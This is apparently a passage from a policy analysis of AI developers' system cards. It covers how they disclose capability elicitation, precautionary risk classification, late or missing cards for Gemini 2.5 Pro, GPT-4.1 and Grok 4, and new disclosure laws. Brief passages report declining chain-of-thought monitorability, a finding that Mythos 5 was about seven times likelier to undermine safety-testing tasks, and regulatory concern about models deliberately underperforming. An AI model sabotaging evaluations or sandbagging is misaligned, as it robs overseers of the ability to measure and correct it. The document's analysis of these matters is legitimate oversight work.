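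These figures are an imperfect measure of system cards. They cover ordinary benchmarks as well as safety tests, and they come from a shared database of results, so they may leave out a setting that a developer mentions only in an appendix.

The GPT-5 card came out in the same month as STREAM, too soon to have followed it, but it is a useful test of STREAM's item on model versions. *Silent Updates* (2026) ranks GPT-5 among the best-documented systems in its sample, and the card is about forty pages long. Yet OpenAI identified the tested models only as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Software developers buy access to dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and because OpenAI left out the date, an outsider who wanted to repeat its tests could not tell which version had produced the published scores.

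Developers have reported more about *chain-of-thought monitorability*, which bears on elicitation. The term means how well someone reading a model's written-out reasoning can catch misbehaviour, including deliberate failure on a test. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first in which a developer reported, as part of a normal release, how much a monitor gains from seeing the reasoning. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI disclosed more and reported that monitorability had notably declined. Google DeepMind published detailed results for Gemini 4 Argon.

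It is a good sign that OpenAI published a decline that made its new model look harder to supervise. But Anthropic defines and measures the same ideas differently, so even if each company is open about its own model, readers can't compare Anthropic's results with the others' to tell which model is easiest to monitor.

### Assuming the danger and relying on safeguards

Some developers responded to strong scores with precautionary classification, which avoids an unexplained verdict. If they cannot rule out a dangerous ability, they assume the model has it and protect the model accordingly.

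In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the safeguards for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, because it could not rule out that the model would give the kind of help with weapons that its policy addressed at that level. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way, according to a later edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, so it no longer had to rely on an assumption in that area. Its case for releasing Astra had to rest on controls, because it was not claiming that the model was too weak to be dangerous.

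This answers Stein-Perlman on one point. If o3's successors beat experts on biology tests and OpenAI treats them as dangerous, its verdict follows from the scores, and it doesn't need to explain why high scores don't mean danger. He noticed the change quickly and in August 2025 wrote a follow-up post, "AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing", meaning that the argument for safety now depended on the safeguards.

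Precautionary classification removes most of the reason to elicit well, or to publish the method, for the threshold that the developer assumes the model has crossed. Suppose a developer requires one set of safeguards for models that score above 50 on some test and a much stronger set for those above 80. With weak elicitation, a new model scores 55. The developer assumes that the model has crossed the lower threshold, adds the first set of safeguards and needs no further testing to justify them. With good elicitation, the model would have scored 85. The weak elicitation did no harm at the lower threshold, because the developer reached the right answer anyway, but it left the model without the stronger safeguards that the policy required.

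Opus 4 had such a higher threshold, ASL-4, and Anthropic tested for it, including through probing by experts. Anthropic again concluded that the model fell short, and that conclusion again depended on how hard the testers had tried. So does the conclusion about novel weapons for Claude Opus 5.5. With Astra, OpenAI has no higher cyber rating left to rule out, but elicitation still helps it learn how much the safeguards have to hold back, and still matters for any other danger in which OpenAI rates the model lower.

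Anthropic also gave the old kind of verdict in the same document, concluding that Claude Sonnet 4 remained below the thresholds of concern. On that basis, it released Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 without the ASL-3 safeguards. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet was less capable than Opus. Stein-Perlman replied that a model can be less capable than a dangerous model and still be dangerous. Anthropic published thresholds for many of the tests, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests had determined its conclusion.

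Heavy reliance on safeguards creates problems, including for outside testers. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5 but has broader restrictions. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 would send users to the older Claude Opus 4.8 for a sometimes "comically" broad range of biology questions.

According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Most testers used an interface where flagged questions got a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on. They then had to decide whether to measure Fable alone or the product as customers would use it. They couldn't test Mythos 5 at all, because Anthropic had not released it to the public. In 2024, outsiders could run the same exercises in a better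 scaffold and show that Meta had under-elicited GPT-4 Turbo. That kind of check becomes harder for outsiders to repeat the more a safety case depends on filters and restricted access.

### Detail that shrank or moved

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, closely compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the findings, which concern the documentation rather than the models.

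It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results. Some depended on internal test software, and others depended on very large computing budgets or on settings that customers can't use. CAISS found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

Disclosure had shrunk in one area, as Anthropic had stopped reporting certain facts about contamination. Contamination happens when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers, so its score overstates its ability. Readers depend on the developer for this information because they can't inspect the training data. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, OpenAI scored zero on 19 of the 20 items about the data behind o3 and o4-mini. Even after this change, CAISS rated Anthropic above the other two companies on contamination.

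CAISS considered the way Anthropic presented some results a more serious problem. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks by working against attempts to test it. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. CAISS considered this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

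The two statements can both be true. Anthropic's claim came from an automated assessment covering many kinds of behaviour, and a model can get much worse in one respect without changing the overall result much. The size of the sevenfold rise is also unclear, because Simula's summary gives only the ratio. The rate could have gone from 1% to 7% or from 0.1% to 0.7%. Anthropic did include the institute's finding in the card, but Mowshowitz at one point gave the card's length as 319 pages, and many readers of a document that long will take in only the headline.

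The last finding concerns elicitation directly. According to CAISS, Anthropic had added a background safeguard that reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. An outside tester who ran into it would have recorded a low score and attributed it to the model rather than the safeguard, whereas an ordinary refusal at least shows the tester that something has intervened.

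Anthropic later changed what appears to be the same safeguard. It recorded in the card's change log that the safeguard on frontier language model development now hands requests to an Opus model, making it the same kind of safeguard as Fable 5's others. This removes the problem for testers, because they can count fallbacks. Anthropic gives no reason for the change in the log, so the entry doesn't show whether critics prompted it.

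Other material moved out of the cards. Under the 2026 version of its safety policy, Anthropic presents its wider arguments about risk in separate Risk Reports. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a long review of the September 2026 card for those models, described the August Risk Report as "highly relevant" too, although the card ran to more than 200 pages.

Anthropic's total disclosure may well have grown as a result. A company that releases a model every few weeks has good reason not to rewrite the same argument each time, and a separate report is easier to share with outside reviewers such as SecureBio.

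The disadvantage is that the test results are in one document and the argument that interprets them is in an earlier one. Anthropic published the Risk Report in August and released new models in September. Unless Anthropic explains in the new card whether the earlier argument still holds for those models, readers have to work that out themselves. McCaslin and colleagues had foreseen something like this in STREAM, which gives credit only for what the developer reports in a single document. They wanted readers to have all the evidence in one place so that they wouldn't miss anything important. If someone repeated the October 2025 comparison on Anthropic's newest cards, this rule could lower Anthropic's marks for explanation even if its public explanations had improved.

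### The security case for saying less

Developers have a respectable reason to hold some detail back, because a full account of how testers got dangerous biological information out of a model would also help someone who wanted to do the same. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, tried to define what developers should disclose about biological tests. Its issue brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, sorts test details by who should see them.

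| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, an example question, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full descriptions of the threat, in-depth methods, detailed interpretation, how testers enhanced the model |
| 3 | Those directly responsible, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, training data, private datasets |

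Elicitation falls mostly in the second tier, under the name "model enhancements". Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish such details, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in the first tier. The Forum suggested that a developer might publish a more general account, such as how many hours the work took or whether the model had tools.

The security argument is much stronger for some details than for others. A dataset that makes a model better at designing pathogens is dangerous in itself. An attacker would learn almost nothing new from the number of attempts, the token limit and the use of a web browser, yet these are much of what a reader needs to interpret a score. Most of the elicitation details in STREAM's minimum are similarly harmless, so security alone can't explain why no test in the three spring 2025 cards met it. Reed and colleagues suggested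 commercial value as another possible reason.

The cards did not follow even the industry's own advice on example questions. The Forum advises developers to publish one question from each benchmark, with hazardous details blacked out if necessary. Reed and colleagues found no example questions in the three cards.

The Forum also reported that some experts think openness should depend on the result. In their view, a developer claiming that its model lacks an ability should publish more, because outsiders need to check the claim and describing an ability the model doesn't have is less dangerous. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may keep most of the potentially harmful detail private and publish little more than the overall level of risk.

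Combined with precautionary classification, this gives a workable rule. Anthropic accepts that Claude Opus 5.5 has knowledge of existing weapons, and could reasonably say little about how it drew that knowledge out. It should say a good deal about how it tried and failed to get the model's help with novel weapons. But the techniques overlap. A prompt or scaffold that gets the most out of the model on novel weapons will probably also improve its help with existing ones, so a full account of the novel-weapons tests could reveal what Anthropic was right to withhold about the tests on existing weapons.

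Both STREAM and the October comparison suggest that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms publicly that the elicitation was sound. Readers still can't check the work themselves, but they no longer have to take the developer's word for it. This works only if the outside body is free to say that the elicitation was poor, but under its standard terms for outside testers, OpenAI approves what they publish.

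## Late and missing cards, and the laws that now require them

Outsiders can object to a missing attempt count or a weak scaffold only if the developer has published a system card. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a major model without one. Google and xAI published theirs some weeks later, but OpenAI never did. Without a card, nobody outside the company could check how hard it had tested for dangerous abilities, even though people were already using the model.

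| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 25 March 2025 | 14 April 2025 | 9 July 2025 |
| Press or public criticism | Late March; Fortune on 9 April | By 17 April | Mid-July |
| Developer's reply | 2 and 3 April: a report is coming, and the model is "experimental" | By 17 April: not a frontier model | July: xAI did the tests |
| First card | 16 April, after 22 days | None | Dated 20 August, after 42 days |

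### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model that anyone could use for free. Transformer pointed out within days that the launch announcement did not mention safety. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the release with three promises Google had made. Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report, including dangerous-capability tests, for every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024.

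Google gave two replies before Nolan and Kahn's article appeared. On 2 April, a spokesperson told them that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because it was an experimental release. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model was ready for full production.

This defence has some merit, because an experimental model may change before its full launch, and a card could then describe a version that no longer exists, as happened with o1. But Google had already finished some tests and could have published those results with a note on the version. According to TIME, it had also given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days before Doshi spoke. The experimental label could also leave a model without a card permanently. Google DeepMind lists no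 card for Gemini 2.0 Pro and explains in a footnote that it released that model "as an experimental model only".

The first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 16 April with a version called Preview. For the general benchmarks it used to advertise the model, Google stated that scores came from single attempts with default settings, gave the exact model identifier, and explained that its scaffold for one coding benchmark drew several solutions and had the model judge them. For dangerous capabilities, it said only that it had run tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, and gave no results, tools or attempt counts.

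On 17 April, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, had called the card "meager". Bankston suspected that Google had not finished its safety testing before the release and still hadn't. Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

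On 28 April, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version. The Future of Life Institute counted eight pages on severe risks and half a page on outside evaluations. Critics then focused on missing details, mainly the scaffold and the number of attempts in the hacking tests.

The published documents neither confirm nor rule out Bankston's suspicion. When Google described to Nolan and Kahn its testing before the March release, it mentioned development evaluations and "assurance evaluations", its standard checks before a release decision, but not the tests under the Frontier Safety Framework. In the first card, Google listed those tests among activities held "prior to release", without specifying whether it meant the March or April release. By the 9 May version, it had removed those words from the passage.

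Google also explained in the May card why it might not have needed to finish these tests first. It sets an alert threshold well below each dangerous level. If a model stays below that threshold, Google assumes that no model built before the next round of tests will reach the dangerous level. Its tests of Gemini 2.0 had therefore made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to be dangerous.

This reasoning depends heavily on how well Google elicited the older model's abilities. Suppose the dangerous level is 80 and the alert level is 60. The old model scores 45 with a weak scaffold, so Google concludes that its successor can't reach 80 before the next tests. A good scaffold would have raised the old model's score to 65, which would have set off the alert and left only 15 points between that model and the dangerous level.

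Google had evidence that its scores could change in this way. In a footnote to the May card, it wrote that Gemini 1.5 Pro now did significantly better on the hacking exercises than in the original report, probably because of improved post-training and a better scaffold. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google concluded that the model was still below the dangerous level, but it did not publish this result until 34 days after releasing the model to the public.

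Google's policy gave readers little basis for judging whether the scaffold had been good enough. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, in force since February 2025, said the company sought to give models "appropriate scaffolding" during tests. Neither the first card nor its May update explained what that meant for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Whether the complaints hurried Google

The dates suggest that Google was clearing a backlog of cards and that press attention affected when it did so. On Google DeepMind's list, the card for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite is dated 10 April 2025, the day after Nolan and Kahn's article. The card for Gemini 2.0 Flash is dated 15 April, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro card followed on 16 April. The list gives the date of each card's latest update, so earlier versions of the first two may have existed.

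Bankston's criticism of 17 April cannot explain Google's decision to publish the dangerous-capability results, because Google had promised them the day before, in a first card that described a report on those tests as "coming soon". The complaints of late March and early April could have prompted that promise, though Google may have planned the report all along. Bankston may have hastened the update, but eleven days is a short time to write up tests unless they were already well advanced.

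### The letter from British lawmakers

The dispute resumed on 29 August 2025, when the campaign group PauseAI UK released an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. They wanted Google to set a timetable for future safety reports and to adopt a common-sense definition of deployment, arguing that it still had a duty to report on a public model even if it called the model experimental.

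PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* makes two accusations. It argues that Google violated only the spirit of its promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it, since Google published late and did not mention outside testing in the first card. It also argues that Google explicitly violated its promise to explain any role that outsiders, such as governments, have in testing, because Google had not answered reporters who asked directly whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model.

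The second accusation is stronger. Google could have kept that promise in one sentence, even if only to state that no government had tested the model, but it mentioned only unnamed "third party external testers" in the updated card.

Google maintained that it was fulfilling its commitments, but it gave TIME the names of outside testers, which it had withheld from Fortune in April. They included Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK institute. Google added that the institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March, which confirmed that the institute could not have influenced the decision to launch. The change from April is good evidence that criticism produced a disclosure, but Google made it in a statement to a magazine, five months after the release.

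### Google's later releases

Google published the card for its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, on time. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about new models, linked to it in his post on launch day, 18 November. Google's faster releases in 2026 don't seem to have ended this practice. Shao (2026) reported that Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, the date listed for its card, after a run of four Flash models in 106 days.

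The record for Gemini 4 Argon is less clear. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reported that Google was rolling the model out first to members of its Fairwind Program, which serves governments and trusted partners. Google DeepMind's list dates the card 13 October, the same day that Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The list again gives the date of the latest update, so it doesn't show whether the partners had the model before Google published a card. If they did, the lapse was much smaller than in March 2025, because a few vetted organisations are easier to monitor than hundreds of millions of users.

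Google published far more about Gemini 4 Argon than it first had about Gemini 2.5 Pro. In his review *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz counted 14 pages in the card and 217 in a separate safety report. He welcomed the length but complained that he often could not tell what the scores meant. The contents pages of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) list a general section on elicitation, one for cyberattacks and one for manipulation. The first two run to roughly a page each, and the third is shorter. The first Gemini 2.5 Pro card had no such sections.

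### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its API on 14 April 2025, two days before Google published its first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". According to Kahn and Nolan, the company argued that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

The argument, that a weaker model should be safe enough to release if a stronger one is, resembles the one OpenAI later made for skipping repeat tests on "pro" versions. It is sound if the stronger model is more capable at every dangerous task and the weaker one's safeguards are at least as good. The fact that o3 beats GPT-4.1 on *many* benchmarks doesn't establish the first condition and has no bearing on the second. OpenAI didn't publish the o3 card until 16 April, so for the first two days after GPT-4.1's release, outsiders could not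 see the tests of the model OpenAI was using for comparison.

Kahn and Nolan instead compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o. Tests of GPT-4o had shown some risk, though below the level that would have stopped its release, and OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable. They concluded that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. They were right that outsiders had no test results for GPT-4.1, but o3 is the more informative comparison. If GPT-4.1 falls between GPT-4o and o3 in every dangerous ability, and OpenAI judged both of those models safe enough, then GPT-4.1 is probably safe enough too. OpenAI could have published a small table showing that GPT-4.1 fell between them.

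In May, OpenAI launched a web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub, with GPT-4.1's scores on refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks and avoiding false answers. These tests measure how the released model behaves and do not involve the kind of elicitation used to test for dangerous capabilities, so the question about GPT-4.1 remained open.

OpenAI has usually published a card with its main releases. The o3 card appeared on launch day, TIME counted GPT-5 among the launches with a same-day report, and the GPT-6 Astra card is dated the day OpenAI began releasing that model. Deep Research was an exception in February 2025, when its card came 22 days late, the same delay as Google's. The complaints about GPT-4.1 therefore did not start the practice of publishing on release day, nor did they lead OpenAI to publish a card for GPT-4.1.

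### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published less about safety testing than the other two. By the spring of 2025, it had reported no dangerous-capability tests and had missed its own deadline for an updated safety policy, which it had promised on 10 February to deliver within three months.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July without a card. Within about a week, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, and Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly criticised the omission. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on the model. His defence was weaker than Google's or OpenAI's because he gave no reason for withholding the results. Readers had only his word that the testing took place and could not judge its quality.

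It is unclear when xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The card is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025", but TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had yet to release any safety report for Grok 4. Either TIME missed the card or xAI posted it after the date on it. If no earlier version existed, the card came out at least six weeks after the model.

In the Grok 4 card, xAI divided the risks into malicious use and loss of control. It introduced Grok 4 as a model with advanced tool use, so a reader would want to know which tools the model had in each dangerous-capability test.

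In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, xAI promised to describe both method and results for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also explained that the model could run as a single agent or in a multi-agent mode, which helps readers interpret the scores because several agents working together may succeed where one fails. The card's date doesn't show whether customers had the model first. xAI has released new models quickly since then, and Engadget's article on Argon already mentions Grok 4.7.

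The sequence of events at xAI fits the view that criticism had an effect. xAI had no record of publishing such tests, and it released a card about six weeks after researchers complained. But a duty under European law took effect on 2 August, between the complaint and the card.

### What the laws require

That duty comes from the European Union's AI Act, which covers developers of general-purpose models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can show it complies by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires developers to publish more but includes less instruction on how to test.

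| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce severe risks | The framework, plus a report for each new frontier model with summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Regulators only | The full framework and model report | Summaries of risks from using models inside the company, and reports of critical incidents |
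| In force | Duties from 2 August 2025, Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| Elicitation | Detailed terms | None |

Of these rules, only the European code has detailed terms on elicitation. Developers that sign it must test with methods that are at least state of the art and keep the risk of under-elicitation low. They must also guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. The code's examples of elicitation methods include extra computing power during the test, better scaffolds and tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning. At a minimum, testers must match what a realistic attacker could get out of the model.

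The code's mention of fine-tuning goes further than OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which gave fine-tuning only as an example for models whose weights the company would release. But the code lists it as one example among several, so a signatory could argue that other methods are enough for a closed model.

The code also requires independent outside evaluators unless the developer shows that the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or searches early and openly and cannot find anyone qualified. The developer must send the full model report to the EU's AI Office by the time it releases the model, or shortly afterwards in limited circumstances. The public does not see this report, which is written under the most exact rule on elicitation. It gets at most a summary, from which the developer may remove sensitive details.

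Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, have a model tested, order a developer to reduce risks, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, which include the three disputed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

SB 53 deals more directly with late cards. A developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and may do so in a system card. Deploying means making the model available to others for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google would have found it hard to argue that this was the main purpose of a free release to hundreds of millions of people, whatever label it used. The law also defines a frontier model by how much computing was used to train it. A developer therefore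 can't avoid the requirement by pointing out that it sells a better model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, although a model trained with less computing would fall outside the law.

A company could comply with SB 53 and still leave readers unable to judge how well it elicited the model's capabilities. It could publish on release day, summarise its tests, and report that the model stayed below the danger level, but omit the scaffold and the number of attempts.

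The law could affect elicitation indirectly, because it also requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Google's earlier promise to seek "appropriate scaffolding" would be nearly impossible to break, whereas a promise to fine-tune every new model for dangerous tasks would be easy to check.

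Most frameworks are closer to the second kind. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and that companies often used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions. Such phrases leave regulators little to verify, and a law that penalizes broken commitments gives cautious companies another reason to keep their commitments vague.

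The scores measure what companies promised, and a company may test better than its framework requires. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that copied the best commitment from each of its rivals would score 54%, so others in the industry have already made many of the missing promises.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have required them to keep records of their tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. Although it didn't use the word "elicitation", that version would have covered it, because repeating a test requires knowing the scaffold, the tools and the number of attempts. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it much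 closer to California's law.

Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits. An auditor who sees the test records could discover that a team allowed only one attempt when its policy called for ten. But if the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, a vague framework limits the audit as much as it limits a regulator.

### Which changes came before the duties

The dates of the main changes in the cards can be set beside the dates of the laws.

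| Change | Date | Duties in force |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI lists which version of o1 each group of tests used | 19 December 2024 | None |
| Google adds dangerous-capability results to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card | 28 April 2025 | None |
| Google explains the harness and attempts in its hacking tests | June 2025 | None |
| Google publishes the Gemini 3 Pro card on release day, with a separate safety report | November 2025 | EU, before enforcement |
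| xAI reports on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation for Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | EU, before enforcement, and California |
| Meta adds a long appendix on scaffolds and prompts | April 2026 | EU, before enforcement, and California |
| Google gives elicitation its own sections in the Argon report | October 2026 | EU, with enforcement, and California |

Criticism explains the first three changes in the table better than it explains any below them. Each followed a specific complaint within weeks or a few months, and no legal duty can account for them. Drafts of the European code had been public since November 2024, so the companies could expect the law, but a draft that might bind them later gave OpenAI little reason to amend the o1 card two weeks after publishing it.

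From August 2025, it becomes hard to tell whether outside criticism or the new laws explain prompt publication. Google published the Gemini 3 Pro card on time, seven weeks after Newsom signed SB 53 and six weeks before it took effect. The company had also spent the spring and summer of 2025 answering complaints about an earlier card that was late, and either the law or the complaints would be enough to explain the timing.

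The topics in the later documents are clearer evidence of the law's influence. The European code names four severe risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Google's May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and deceptive alignment. The Argon report's main risk sections match the code's four, and its title closely resembles the code's name for the document, a Safety and Security Model Report. xAI's card for Grok 4.20 covers the same four risks. The Grok 4 card referred to a "Risk Management Framework", but the Grok 4.20 card refers to a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", which is nearly identical to the term in SB 53.

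The people who complained about missing cards had asked for test results, but not for this particular list. Companies may also have had their own reasons to study manipulation, but it is unlikely to be a coincidence that two competitors used the same four headings after the code appeared.

The law explains less of what the companies publish about elicitation. Google put a paragraph headed "Elicitation" in its Gemini 2.5 technical report before the final code came out. Meta publicly refused to sign the code in July 2025 but still published its appendix on scaffolds the following April. Neither the code nor SB 53 requires a developer to show the public how it elicited a model's abilities. The law may explain why Google wrote the elicitation sections for Argon, since the AI Office must receive that information. Once the text exists, publishing it takes little effort, and a company that critics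 have faulted for secrecy has something to gain by doing so.

### Critics in the drafting of the rules

Criticism of missing cards came too late to have shaped most of the European code, because its drafters had published a third draft two weeks before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Broader criticism of how companies test had more time to reach them. But although Bowen and colleagues asked for results with and without safeguards, their paper cannot have been the source of the matching term in the code, which was already in a draft when the paper came out.

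California's legislative record is closer to the complaints. In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature noted that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Bankston had said much the same to Fortune in April 2025, when he called on lawmakers to impose clear transparency requirements that companies could not shirk. The legislature named no company or critic in the findings. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, credited a report that the governor had commissioned from a group of academics, so the complaints may have reached the law through that report, or they may have described a problem that everyone could see.

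Legislators also left out some of what critics wanted. They removed a requirement for yearly outside audits from SB 53 before passing the bill.

British parliamentarians had made the most formal protest, but no comparable law followed quickly in Britain. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time of the letter, had said while campaigning in 2024 that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, the government had reportedly delayed its plans in order to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach, according to TIME.
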